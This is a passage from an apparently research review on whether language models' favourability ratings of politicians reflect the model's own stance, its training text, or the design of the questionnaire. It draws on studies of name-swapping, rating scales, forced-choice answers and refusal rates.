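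Peterson's experiment with news outlets shows how much the first kind of problem can matter. He told six models about plans to promote or oppose various outlets and scored the replies as praise, neutral or criticism. The models seemed to favour outlets on the left, but outlets at the political extremes also had poor reliability ratings. Once Peterson adjusted for reliability, left–right position had almost no effect in most models, though two, Llama-3-70B and Qwen-1.5-32B, still favoured the left under both ideology ratings he tried. A lean against unreliable sources would still be a stance, but not a partisan one. Rozado made no such adjustment for public figures, so part of his gap could reflect some other difference between the two groups.

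### Whether models favour leaders from home

Peterson applied the same method to politicians. He compiled a list of 398 leaders, made up of those on Wikipedia's list of heads of state and government in June 2024 and some other well-known figures. He told each model about ten plans concerning each leader, five supportive and five hostile, such as promoting or opposing the person on social media. GPT-3.5-turbo scored the replies, counting praise for a hostile plan against the leader. Four of the six models were American, one was French (Mixtral-8x22B) and one was Chinese (Qwen-1.5-32B).

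The models largely agreed on which leaders to praise and which to criticise, although Claude-3-Sonnet stayed neutral more often than the rest.

To test for home-country favouritism, Peterson fitted a regression that can be simplified as

praise = model effect + country effect + β × home

Here "home" is 1 when the leader and the model's developer come from the same country, and 0 otherwise. The model effect accounts for a model's tendency to praise everyone, and the country effect accounts for the general reputation of a country's leaders. β is the remaining extra praise for leaders from home. Peterson found no statistically significant effect, and in his chart of prominent leaders, Qwen did not appear to favour Chinese leaders or Mixtral French ones.

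This seems to conflict with DeepSeek's high rating of Xi, but the conflict shrinks when Chang and colleagues' overall ratings are adjusted similarly. After subtracting each model's average and each leader's average, DeepSeek's rating of Xi is 0.58 points higher than those averages predict, while Mistral's rating of Macron is 0.15 points lower. GPT-4o and Grok rate Biden 0.26 and 0.13 points higher than predicted, and their ratings of Trump are within 0.1 points of the prediction. The average difference over all six home pairings is only 0.13 points. A single coefficient for all models, like Peterson's, could easily fail to show a preference that is strong in one model and weak or absent in the others.

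Peterson also notes that few of his cases pair a model with a leader from its own country, which gives the test little statistical power, and that the country effects may absorb some of the favouritism he was looking for. The studies also tested different Chinese models, released at different times, and used different measures. A model might give Xi a high rating when asked for one and still reply neutrally to a user who plans to promote him.

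Even in Chang and colleagues' data, the favouritism seems to concern Xi more than China. DeepSeek's English rating of China was only 0.04 points higher than GPT-4o's, while its rating of Xi was 1.38 points higher. When the researchers asked for a rating of Xi with a justification, DeepSeek's intermediate reasoning mentioned needing to avoid commentary on domestic policies, which suggests that its developer trained it to treat him as a special case. FavScore also provides evidence against a broader national pattern, since the two Chinese models separated democratic from authoritarian leaders more sharply in English than four of the five American models did.

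### Evidence from 2026

Newer studies find similar leans, but they measure views of posts, countries and policies rather than ratings of named leaders. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 4,600 social media posts by about 200 politicians from 23 countries, translated into English where necessary. For each post, the models answered five differently worded questions with support, oppose, neutral or not sure, and also wrote a reply and a comment. Most models tended to support posts from Ukrainian political groups and oppose those from Russia's ruling party, which fits the earlier ratings of Zelenskyy and Putin.

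The researchers counted a multiple-choice stance only if at least four of the five answers agreed and none took the opposite side. They then discarded posts where the free text conflicted with that stance. This is a stricter test than asking one question many times, but it also guarantees that the published leans are consistent, and they describe only the posts that passed.

*Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) tested how often models pick a country as the more uncooperative one, across eight functions of the UN Security Council. In six of the eight, every model picked China more often than an unbiased baseline would imply. For France, the direction of the deviation from the baseline varied by model.

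On domestic politics, The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports a Washington Post test of six leading models, in which GPT-5.5 gave the most skewed answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time. Rozado had ranked two earlier Gemini models as the most left-leaning of his 20. The comparison is rough because the tests differ, but it suggests that a model's lean can change considerably between generations. Such a stance belongs to a particular version of a model, so the 2025 ratings of named leaders may not hold for its successors.

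### Whether the measures share a source

Ratings, tone and praise often point the same way, which makes it unlikely that the survey scale alone produces the lean. But the three may not be independent evidence, because they could all reflect the same training text. If most of the training text about a leader is hostile, a model may give him a low rating, describe him coldly and discourage his supporters. None of these studies compares a model's rating of a leader with the tone of its own prose about the same leader, so they show only that the measures match in general direction.

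Some results suggest that different models' answers have a common source. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) had models predict how favourably Americans viewed Trump in polls during the 2024 campaign, and the predictions were close to one another even where they differed from the poll results. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) had models rate how well various adjectives fitted the candidates, and the models abstained more often on "incompetent" and "ethical" than on "popular" and "divisive". "Popular" and "divisive" describe a candidate's reputation, which a model can report without judging the candidate.

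A defender of the stance reading can reply that people also get many of their opinions from what they read, and those opinions are still considered their own. The stance reading is stronger if the lean goes beyond the training text. Rozado's comparison of conversational models with six base models, which have not been trained as assistants, offers some evidence that it does. The base models also favoured left-of-centre figures, but much more mildly, so the later training may have strengthened a lean that began with the text. Rozado is cautious about this because base models often write incoherently, which could make a lean of the same size look smaller.

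## The view that the score repeats what the training text says about a person

A low rating for a president may reflect what the model's training text says about him. On this view, the number summarises that text and doesn't reveal the model's own lean, just as an approval poll doesn't reveal the pollster's. The score might summarise other people's opinions of the president, or it might summarise his record, meaning what he did in office and how it turned out. These two versions of the view make different predictions. If the economy collapses but voters forgive the president, the score should hold up if it summarises opinions and fall if it summarises his record.

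### Three questions behind one rating

A model that receives a request to rate a politician could be answering any of three questions:

- The opinion question: what do you think of this person?
- The popularity question: what do people think of this person?
- The record question: how well has this person done?

Someone's opinion of a public figure can differ widely from their beliefs about the figure's popularity or success. A person who detests a governor can accept that 60% of voters like her and that she balanced the budget. A model's score does not show which of the two it reflects, and the questionnaires mix them. Chang and colleagues' answer labels combine opinion with success, and FavScore averages approval with economic forecasts. An assistant trained to avoid political opinions might also rate a figure's popularity when a researcher meant to ask for its opinion.

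A direct test would ask the same model all three questions about leaders who are popular despite a poor record or unpopular despite a good one. If the opinion rating followed the popularity estimate, that would support the version of this view in which the score repeats other people's opinions. The existing evidence is less direct.

### Ratings that changed with the text

The clearest case is a study in which Jiang and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-2 on Republican tweets and another on Democratic tweets, because only the tweets differed between the copies. After the words "Dr. Fauci is a", the Republican copy's most likely next words were "liar" (3.0%) and "joke" (2.7%), while the Democratic copy's was "hero" (10.4%). When the researchers ranked the 16 public figures among the study's 30 names by average tone, the other party's politicians ranked low for each copy.

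Andrew Yang, a Democratic presidential candidate, was an exception because both copies of the model rated him highly. The researchers suspect that this reflects who uses Twitter. When they averaged the tone of the tweets that mentioned each person, without using the model, Yang ranked first among Democratic users and third among Republican users. The copies had apparently picked up this oddity from their training text.

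Averaging the tweets directly identified the friendlier party for 28 of the 30 names, compared with about 29 for the best version of the models. 65% of the Republican copy's completions and 70% of the Democratic copy's already appeared in the training tweets. The researchers trained each copy on its tweets ten times, which encourages such repetition. The experiment can't show how much of a current assistant's rating comes from text and how much from later training.

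Chatbots that search the web can also pick up text written after their training. The Straits Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) reports that chatbots offered only basic information about Dustin Lloyd, a candidate for Missouri's state legislature. After he published a question-and-answer page on his campaign website, their answers connected his background with his policy goals. This is one candidate's experience and it involved no rating, but it suggests that a single page, possibly written by the politician himself, may be enough to change what chatbots say about an obscure politician.

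### Scores that reflect knowledge

A model's score for a politician does not necessarily express an evaluation. In *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, O'Hagan and Schein (2023) asked GPT-3.5-turbo to place the members of the 2015–2017 US Senate on an ideological scale. The scores correlated highly with three established measures, which political scientists derive from senators' votes, their campaign contributions, and the words in their tweets and speeches.

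Wu and colleagues (2023) reached a similar result by a different route, which O'Hagan and Schein describe. They never asked for a number. They asked which of two senators was more liberal, repeated this for many pairs, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise choices into a scale. It gives each senator i a position θ and assumes that

P(model picks i over j) = e^θᵢ ÷ (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

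If two senators' positions differ by 1, the model should pick the more liberal one about 73% of the time. The resulting scale correlated highly with the established ones. Pairwise questions are slower than asking for scores, but they don't require the model to use a numerical scale consistently.

When O'Hagan and Schein asked GPT-4 to place Bernie Sanders on a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right), it suggested −6 to −8 and cited his support for Medicare for All. This score describes Sanders's politics and is not a sign that GPT-4 dislikes him. A favourability score could also be a description of the person, but that is much harder to check. Votes provide an outside measure of how left-wing a senator is, and polls provide one of popularity, but there is no such measure of how favourably a model ought to rate someone.

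### Answering on behalf of the public

Models can repeat other people's opinions in their ratings only if they have learned what those opinions are. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* by having ChatGPT play invented respondents and rate 11 social and political groups on feeling thermometers. The invented respondents' demographic and political characteristics came from real participants in the 2016 and 2020 ANES surveys. ChatGPT's average ratings were close to those of the real participants.

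ChatGPT's average ratings closely matched those in the ANES data, but its ratings varied less than real people's, and the statistical relationships between respondents' characteristics and their ratings often differed from those in the ANES data. A model can evidently reproduce roughly how warmly Americans feel towards a group on average without reproducing how much they disagree about it. The averages may match partly because the model memorised published ANES results.

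Later work is less encouraging about invented respondents. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, compared two models' answers with more than 70,000 real answers from the US part of the World Values Survey. Describing a respondent to the model did not clearly improve the match overall and often made it worse. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) found that invented respondents do poorly on rare and idiosyncratic answers. Both papers concern surveys in general, not ratings of politicians.

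For a famous politician, the overall figure can be fairly accurate. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* puts the error in model-generated approval of Donald Trump at around 4 percentage points for the whole population and more than 10 points within subgroups. Verasight sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in finding fault with artificial ones, which makes its concession about Trump's overall approval more credible. Its later article, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, concludes that the method works for partisan opinion on a few prominent questions and fails on almost everything else.

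### Harris and Trump in the 2024 campaign

In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata examined the popularity question on its own, using data from a project that had queried models almost daily during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The prompt described an exit poll question about whether voters had a favourable or unfavourable opinion of a candidate, and told the model to predict the percentage giving each answer. On 23 September, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted 42% favourable and 51% unfavourable for Kamala Harris, with the rest giving no answer.

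The researchers averaged such predictions for each of nine configurations, some of which were the same model with and without internet access, and compared the averages with five polls from July to October. The polls showed a nearly even split, but all nine configurations overestimated Harris's favourability. The median prediction was about 60%, roughly 10 to 15 points above the polls' average, and GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo predicted more than 80%.

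The predictions for Trump were closer to the polls and to one another, with a range of less than about 10 points. They were typically 5 to 8 points below the Quinnipiac and Gallup polls but above those from Ipsos, ABC and CNN. The largest gap was with ABC, at 10 to 15 points. Quinnipiac and ABC had polled on the same days in August, so part of the apparent error for Trump is disagreement between pollsters. The prompt also asked about voters, whereas three of the five polls sampled all adults, but that mismatch could hardly turn an even split into 80%.

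An unbalanced body of text could produce errors like those for Harris. Suppose 47% of the public likes a candidate, and each supporter writes twice as much about her as each of the others. Supporters then produce

(0.47 × 2) ÷ (0.47 × 2 + 0.53) = 64%

of the text, and a model that treated the text as a poll would predict 64%. To reach 80%, each supporter would have to write about four and a half times as much. This is only an illustration, but it shows that a summary can be faithful to the text and still be badly wrong about the public.

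A general shortage of conservative writing should have pushed the predictions for Trump clearly below the polls, so it does not explain the pattern well. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the models had far more material about Trump and had to extrapolate for Harris, who became a candidate only that summer. This explanation also seems incomplete, because Harris had been vice president since 2021 and pollsters had asked about her throughout. Internet access did not reliably bring the predictions closer to the polls, so missing recent information was probably not the main problem.

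The Harris comparison includes only the nine configurations that gave usable predictions, all of them models from 2024 or earlier. Claude 3 Haiku made predictions for Trump but declined to do so for Harris, with the stated aim of avoiding partisan predictions, and GPT-4 gave no usable figures for either.

The researchers stress that they measured the models' estimates of public opinion, not the models' own preferences, but the two may be hard to separate. People tend to overestimate how many others share their views, and a model that leans towards Harris might do the same. Testing base models would help show whether any such error was already present after pre-training.

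### The same sentence with a different name

A person's record and reputation usually go together, so an ordinary rating cannot separate their effects. Researchers can separate them better by keeping the described conduct fixed and changing only the name. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences, most of them from European news. They left out sentences that would become false or ungrammatical with a different name. Seven models then labelled each sentence as positive, neutral or negative towards the person named. One sentence credits someone of limited means with helping to solve a conflict, and its correct label is the same whoever is named.

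They measured inconsistency with entropy, which is zero when a model gives a sentence the same label for every name:

H = −Σ p(k)·log₂ p(k), over the three labels k

p(k) is the share of names that receive label k. If a model labels a sentence positive for 80% of the names, neutral for 15% and negative for 5%, the entropy is 0.88 bits, where the maximum is 1.58. The study's score is the average entropy over all sentences. It was above zero for all seven models in all six languages, although the political pattern was stronger in some languages than in others.

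On average, the models gave more positive labels to politicians on the left and in the centre, and more negative ones to those on the right and far right. This matches the partisan lean that Rozado found in free text. The pattern was stronger in larger models than in smaller ones from the same family. The labels also grouped politicians in a recognisable way. In English, Olaf Scholz's labels resembled those of Pedro Sánchez, another European social democrat, and Joe Biden's resembled Kamala Harris's.

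The researchers then replaced each politician's name with an invented one matched for gender, birth year and country. Most of the political differences disappeared, and the models became more consistent and slightly more accurate. Small differences remained. Women's names got more positive labels than men's, and Russian and other non-Western names got lower ones. A name can therefore affect a label even when no text about the person exists, but most of the effect comes from what the model has learned about real politicians.

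Labels that change when only the name is swapped count against the record version. The sentence fixes what the person did, so a label based on conduct would stay the same whatever the name. The version about other people's opinions predicts the change, because a model could label a neutral sentence more negatively if the name in it often appears in hostile text. The stance view also predicts the change, so swapping names can't show which of the two is right.

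A defender of the record version could reply that readers associate a name with the person's record. If a sentence credits a notoriously corrupt minister with ending a dispute, a reader may reasonably suspect irony. That could explain some individual labels, but it is a less convincing explanation for differences between whole political camps, unless politicians on the right have worse records as a group, which is itself a matter of opinion.

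### When countries swap roles

Newer models show a similar effect with countries. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) wrote hypothetical conflicts in which one country attacks or otherwise wrongs another, then swapped the two countries and changed nothing else. Seven models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, classified the act under international law, rated its severity, or argued for one side. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, compared each pair of answers and scored the differences in five respects, such as loaded language and how the answers assigned responsibility. The total runs from 0 for equal treatment to 15.

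All seven models treated countries in conflict or political tension less evenly than invented countries or uncontroversial pairs such as France and Germany. Average scores for the contested pairs ranged from 2.87 to 4.96, between 0.50 and 2.11 points above the same model's score for the control pairs. Two long answers always differ somewhat, so the researchers also measured the effect of only rewording the first sentence of the prompt. Swapping the countries produced scores 1.24 points higher than rewording did for contested pairs, and 0.57 points higher for control pairs.

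Treatment was most uneven for China and Taiwan (5.33) and for Russia and Ukraine (5.24), and least uneven for Ethiopia and Eritrea (2.89). This fits the view that models absorb opinions from text, since heavily discussed conflicts should then produce the largest effects. But when China was involved, the two Qwen models' treatment was far more uneven than that of the other models. Qwen's developer is Chinese, so it may have used different text or trained the models to handle China with special care.

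The record version of this view fits these country comparisons better than it fits comparisons of politicians' names. In 22% of the contested pairs, the smaller Qwen model rejected the premise for only one of the two countries, for instance by calling the described events factually wrong. Without the pairs in which it rejected a premise, its score fell from 4.96 to 3.27, compared with 2.85 for the control pairs. Much of its unequal treatment came from comparing the scenario with what it had learned about the countries. Abboud and colleagues acknowledge that real names can bring in historical associations and make one version seem more plausible. Using history this way is still a mistake when the prompt stipulates the facts, but a different one from repeating hostile opinions.

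### A ranking treated as a statement of fact

The difference between a record and an opinion became a legal matter in Missouri. On 23 June 2025, MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, asked six chatbots to "Rank the last five presidents from best to worst ..." Gemini, ChatGPT and Meta AI ranked Trump last, Grok and DeepSeek ranked him first, and Microsoft's Copilot declined to answer.

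On 9 July, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. His office's press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, calls the prompt a "straightforward historical question". In the letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) accused the company's chatbot, Copilot, of disregarding "objective historical facts" and suggested that it might have broken the state's consumer-protection law. He demanded internal documents on why it had ranked Trump unfavourably. He also wrote that Copilot had put Trump last, but it was the only chatbot that had refused to give a ranking.

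Bailey treated the prompt as a question about Trump's record, pointing to the move of the US embassy to Jerusalem, the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states, and Trump's Jewish relatives. When the Jewish Telegraphic Agency put the question to ChatGPT, the answer cited Trump's dinner with the antisemite Nick Fuentes, his use of the slur "shylock" and his accusation that Jews who vote for Democrats are disloyal, according to JTA's *Missouri's top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low*. Both lists are factual, so the record alone does not settle the ranking, which depends on which facts count as evidence about antisemitism and how much weight each gets.

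The chatbots' explanations in the original test also show that a ranking can depend only loosely on the facts. Gemini counted Trump's remarks after the 2017 far-right rally in Charlottesville against him, while DeepSeek credited him with condemning extremism afterwards. Meta AI ranked Biden first even though, according to its answer, its search results contained no direct information about his stance on antisemitism. MRC Free Speech America reported one answer per chatbot, so it is unclear how stable the rankings were. DeepSeek also answered without web search, which some of the others could use, so the chatbots may have been summarising different text.

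In *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, an article in the technology newsletter Platformer, two law professors say the companies had a strong legal position. Genevieve Lakier argues that an attorney general cannot threaten a consumer-protection case to change how a company's product ranks the president. Evelyn Douek calls the idea that such a list could be fraudulent "performatively ridiculous". OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment or did not respond.

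FIRE, a free-speech organisation that opposed the letters, reports in *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech* that no lawsuit followed and that Bailey has since left office. The wider complaint has now reached the Federal Trade Commission, which in July 2026 asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about alleged political bias in chatbots, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026).

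## The view that the score is produced by the questionnaire

A model with no particular opinion of a prime minister may still have to choose between four answers, and its choice could depend on which answer comes first, how the researcher words the question or whether the scale has a midpoint. On this view, such details largely produce the rating. In the strong version, a different questionnaire would rank the leaders differently, while in the weaker version it would only raise or lower all their scores by a similar amount. Most of the evidence comes from questions that aren't about politicians, so judging which version it supports takes some care.

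### Answer order and wording in earlier models

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 multiple-choice questions from a US census survey to 43 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They labelled the answers A, B and so on, recorded the probability of each letter, and repeated every question with the answers in different orders. A model that responds only to content should then choose A in 1/k of cases, where k is the number of answers. They defined the departure from this as

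A-bias = P(A) − 1/k

If a model picks A 80% of the time on a two-answer question, whatever A stands for, its A-bias is 0.3. All the models had a substantial A-bias, and models with a few billion parameters or fewer had the strongest.

Averaging over the different orders removes this bias. Base models' averaged responses were close to an even split between the answers, whatever the question. Models trained as assistants varied more from question to question, but even GPT-4, whose answers came closest to the census figures, was nearer to an even split than to the census on 19 of the 25 questions.

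These questions are an extreme case because they ask about the respondent's sex, health insurance and recent births, and a language model has no true answers to them. A question about Vladimir Putin is different, because the training text contains a great deal about him. The experiment mainly shows what happens when a model has no basis for an answer, which may also be true when a researcher asks whether the leader of a very small country keeps promises.

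People are also sensitive to how a question is asked. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models react to the same changes as people do. They built 2,578 pairs of original and altered questions from Pew surveys, and collected 50 answers to each version from nine variants of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. Some alterations, such as reversing the order of the answers or opening with "Wouldn't you agree that", sway people. Others were typing errors and scrambled letters, which do not affect people's answers.

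None of the nine models matched the human pattern on all five kinds of change that sway people, and all of them changed their answers significantly in response to typing errors or scrambled letters. Training on human feedback made models less sensitive to most of the changes that sway people, but more sensitive to the errors. Where both a base model and its chat version reacted significantly to an error, the chat version's reaction was 81% larger on average.

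One of the alterations removed the middle answer from a five-point scale. People who would have chosen the middle tend to choose the mild answers on either side instead, and most of the models trained on human feedback shifted that way more strongly than the base models. FavScore has no middle answer, so some of its "approve" and "disapprove" answers may have been neutral if the scale had allowed it. That would help explain why the averages are so close to the midpoint.

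### Forced and free answers to political statements

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire of 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned". Like FavScore, it offers four answers and no neutral one. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models. Ten of those studies instructed the models to pick one of the four answers. Röttger and colleagues examined how models responded without that instruction.

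Four of the ten models tested gave no valid answers, and another gave only one. The most compliant, a version of Mistral 7B, gave valid answers to 76% of the statements. The researchers read 100 of the invalid replies. In 95, the model emphasised that it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it argued both sides, but only six were plain refusals. A neutral option would have captured some of these replies, though many were too nuanced for any fixed list of answers.

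The researchers then added increasingly forceful instructions, ending with a warning that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 mostly complied with all of them, while the two GPT-4 versions gave few or no valid answers with any of them. The Llama 2 models followed firm instructions but stopped answering when the prompt mentioned bad consequences. Whether a model appears to have political opinions therefore depends partly on how forcefully the prompt demands an answer.

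Wording mattered even among valid answers. The researchers tried ten near-identical ways of asking for an opinion, such as replacing "opinion" with "view". GPT-3.5's position on the test's economic and social axes ranged from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4), a larger gap than the test's website showed between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. On 23 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 agreed under one wording and disagreed under another. The direction of its lean was much more stable than the size, and all ten wordings placed both GPT-3.5 and Mistral in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart.

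The researchers also asked both models to argue for or against each statement in free text, such as a blog post or speech. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement. Random noise would have produced changes in both directions, so either the fixed answers encourage agreement or the writing task encourages disagreement.

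Many researchers still use fixed answers. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that open-ended answers would be impractical with millions of responses, and cites David Rozado's finding that the direction of models' political bias is consistent across questionnaires. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also uses 62 statements with four possible answers, none of them neutral. It limits each reply to five tokens and discards any that a program cannot read. This saves money but leaves no room for an explanation that could reveal hedging.

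### Rating scales and newer models

Some of these problems persist in models released after 2023. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) reports that the rate of choosing option A varied substantially between test conditions. Similar levels of agreement with human choices could accompany quite different mixtures of answers.

The best recent evidence on scales comes from Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*. They had five models of 2026, including GPT 5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, score 11,700 texts for political leaning, sentiment or toxicity. The scales had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, ran either from a negative number to a positive one or upwards from 0 or 1, and allowed either whole numbers only or decimals as well. To compare them, the researchers converted each rating r on a scale from a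 to b into a share of the range:

z = (r − a) ÷ (b − a)

When all scales are converted to a range from 0 to 1, a 2 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes 0.25 and a 3 on a scale from 0 to 10 becomes 0.30. Changing one feature of the scale moved a text's score by about 0.10 on average, and about 20% of texts moved to a different third of the range, for example from "left" to "centre". Detailed scoring criteria did not reduce these changes, which suggests that they come from turning a judgement into a number rather than from vague instructions. The changes were smaller when the open models reasoned more before answering.

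A change of 0.10 is 10 degrees on a feeling thermometer, or 0.20 on FavScore's scale from −1 to +1. That is larger than the gap in English between democratic and authoritarian leaders in seven of the eight FavScore models. The gap is less fragile than this comparison suggests, because 0.10 is the average size of the change for a single text, regardless of direction. Across dozens of leaders, changes in opposite directions would partly cancel, and changes in the same direction would raise or lower both groups, so the gap would be affected less than an individual leader's score.

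*Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) compares 0–100 ratings with a five-point scale, using models that grade answers to benchmark questions. Switching from the five-point scale to the 0–100 scale changed 5% to 9% of grades by more than a tenth of the range on five benchmarks, and 24% of grades by that much on a sixth.

Models also tend to use only a few of the available numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, how confident they were in their answers to factual and mathematical questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, each model used between 15 and 28 different numbers, and its three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini reported a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions, though only 79% of those answers were correct. When the researchers changed the range to 60–100, the ratings still clustered near the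 top.

People bunch their ratings too, as Weisberg and Miller's respondents did around the labels on the old thermometer card. But models' bunching can be more extreme and hard to spot from their explanations. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 15 law exam essays on a scale with half-point steps and gave every essay either 3.5 or 7.5, although its written justifications were coherent legal analyses. If a model rated senators this way, a slight difference between two of them could become a four-point gap, while larger differences could disappear.

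Models' scores for political texts bunch in a similar way. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) summarises work by Licht and colleagues, who had models score texts from several political science datasets and found that the scores clustered around a few values. The results differed from those people had produced by comparing texts in pairs. None of these experiments rated public figures, so it is still unclear how strongly thermometer ratings of politicians bunch.

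A shorter scale does not completely solve the problem, because the best scale seems to depend on the task. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found the closest agreement between models and people on a 0–5 scale and the weakest on a 0–10 scale. For confidence ratings, Dai and Wang found that 0–5 was the worst of five scales and 0–20 the best. A researcher who asks models to rate politicians should probably use at least two scales.

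### What the favourability studies checked

Chang and colleagues' checks covered question order, invented names and sampling temperature, but not the wording or the scale.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used one wording for each FavScore question, and their rewording experiment covered role models instead. They say they asked whether the model "approves or disapproves" because asking only whether it approves could invite agreement. But only 11 of the 39 questions listed in their appendix mention both possibilities. The other 28 ask, for example, whether a leader is honest or whether the economy will improve. The prompt also lists the answers in a fixed order, from "strongly disapprove" to "strongly approve".

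Averaging over 39 questions reduces the effect of odd wording in any one of them, but not the effect of features that all the questions share, such as the answer labels and the missing midpoint. A shared feature changes the gap between regime types only if it affects the two groups of leaders differently. For example, a model that knows little about a leader might choose "neutral" if it could, but without that option it may answer based on the country's reputation. Forced choice could then create a gap among obscure leaders that reflects opinions of their countries.

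The researchers tested a neutral option only on the F-scale. Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B answered it in English and Mandarin, once with six answer options and once with seven. After adjustment for the length of the scale, the average changed by 0.02 to 0.32 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

That result offers limited reassurance. The largest change, for Llama in English, is bigger than the difference between Gemini's English and Mandarin averages on the same questionnaire (0.23). The researchers used a statistical test for unrelated samples, although both versions contained the same 30 statements. A paired test would have been better at detecting a shift. The average can also stay stable while answers become neutral, if mild agreement and mild disagreement move to the middle in equal numbers.

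Gemini's refusals also suggest that a neutral option would matter more for questions about named leaders than for F-scale statements. Gemini gave a usable answer to every F-scale statement, but not to 16% of the English FavScore questions and 25% of the Mandarin ones.

### The reply that ratings are consistent

One reply to the view that the questionnaire produces the score is that models often give nearly the same number each time. In *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) had models place the Democratic and Republican parties on ten ANES issues, mostly on seven-point scales, and predict how each party's supporters would answer a questionnaire about moral values. These ratings describe where the parties and their supporters stand and don't measure how favourably the model rates them.

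To check reliability, the researchers ran each prompt 20 times and calculated the ratings' coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Llama 2 70B gave the same rating every time on nearly every ANES question, and GPT-4's coefficient never exceeded 0.21. GPT-3.5 and Gemini reached about 0.57 on individual items. If the average rating were 3 on a scale of 1 to 7, that would be a standard deviation of about 1.7 points.

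Jeoung and colleagues take values below 1 as a sign of high consistency. But on a scale from 1 to 7, the coefficient cannot exceed about 1.13 even if a model gives only the two most extreme answers, so a value below 1 is weak evidence. The low values for Llama and GPT-4 are better evidence, but only of consistency when the same prompt is repeated. The researchers introduce the check by noting that numerical ratings can be sensitive to wording, but they never varied the wording, so the check does not test for that sensitivity. It would also fail to detect a model that always favours option A.

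The better reply is that leans tend to keep their direction when the method changes. The two models that Röttger and colleagues tested with different wordings stayed in the same quarter of the chart every time, and Rozado found similar political leans in questionnaires and free text. These findings count against the strong version of the questionnaire view, at least for broad political leans, but they don't show that a gap of 0.15 between two groups of leaders would remain with a new set of questions.

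### Refusals and hedged answers

FavScore's missing answers are a more specific problem, because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if a program cannot find a valid answer in it. The figures therefore include replies with broken formatting as well as genuine refusals. They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the explanations for 500 usable answers per model and language, and mark each as a direct answer, a hedge or a complete refusal. The last four columns of the table show hedges and refusals as percentages of these usable answers.

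| Model | No usable answer, English | No usable answer, Mandarin | Hedged, English | Hedged, Mandarin | Refusal in explanation, English | Refusal in explanation, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 8.0% | 8.4% | 9.0% | 2.4% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.0% | 33.9% | 14.6% | 43.2% | 12.4% | 23.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0% | 0.4% | 26.2% | 49.0% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.9% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
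| Grok 3 Beta | 0.3% | 68.5% | 0.4% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.5% | 12.9% | 2.2% | 11.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 3.4% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 3.6% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Grok answered almost all the English questions but gave no usable answer to more than two thirds of the Mandarin ones. When it did answer, it nearly always took a position. Llama almost always returned a rating but hedged in about half of its Mandarin explanations. A low refusal rate therefore doesn't guarantee that a model is expressing a view.

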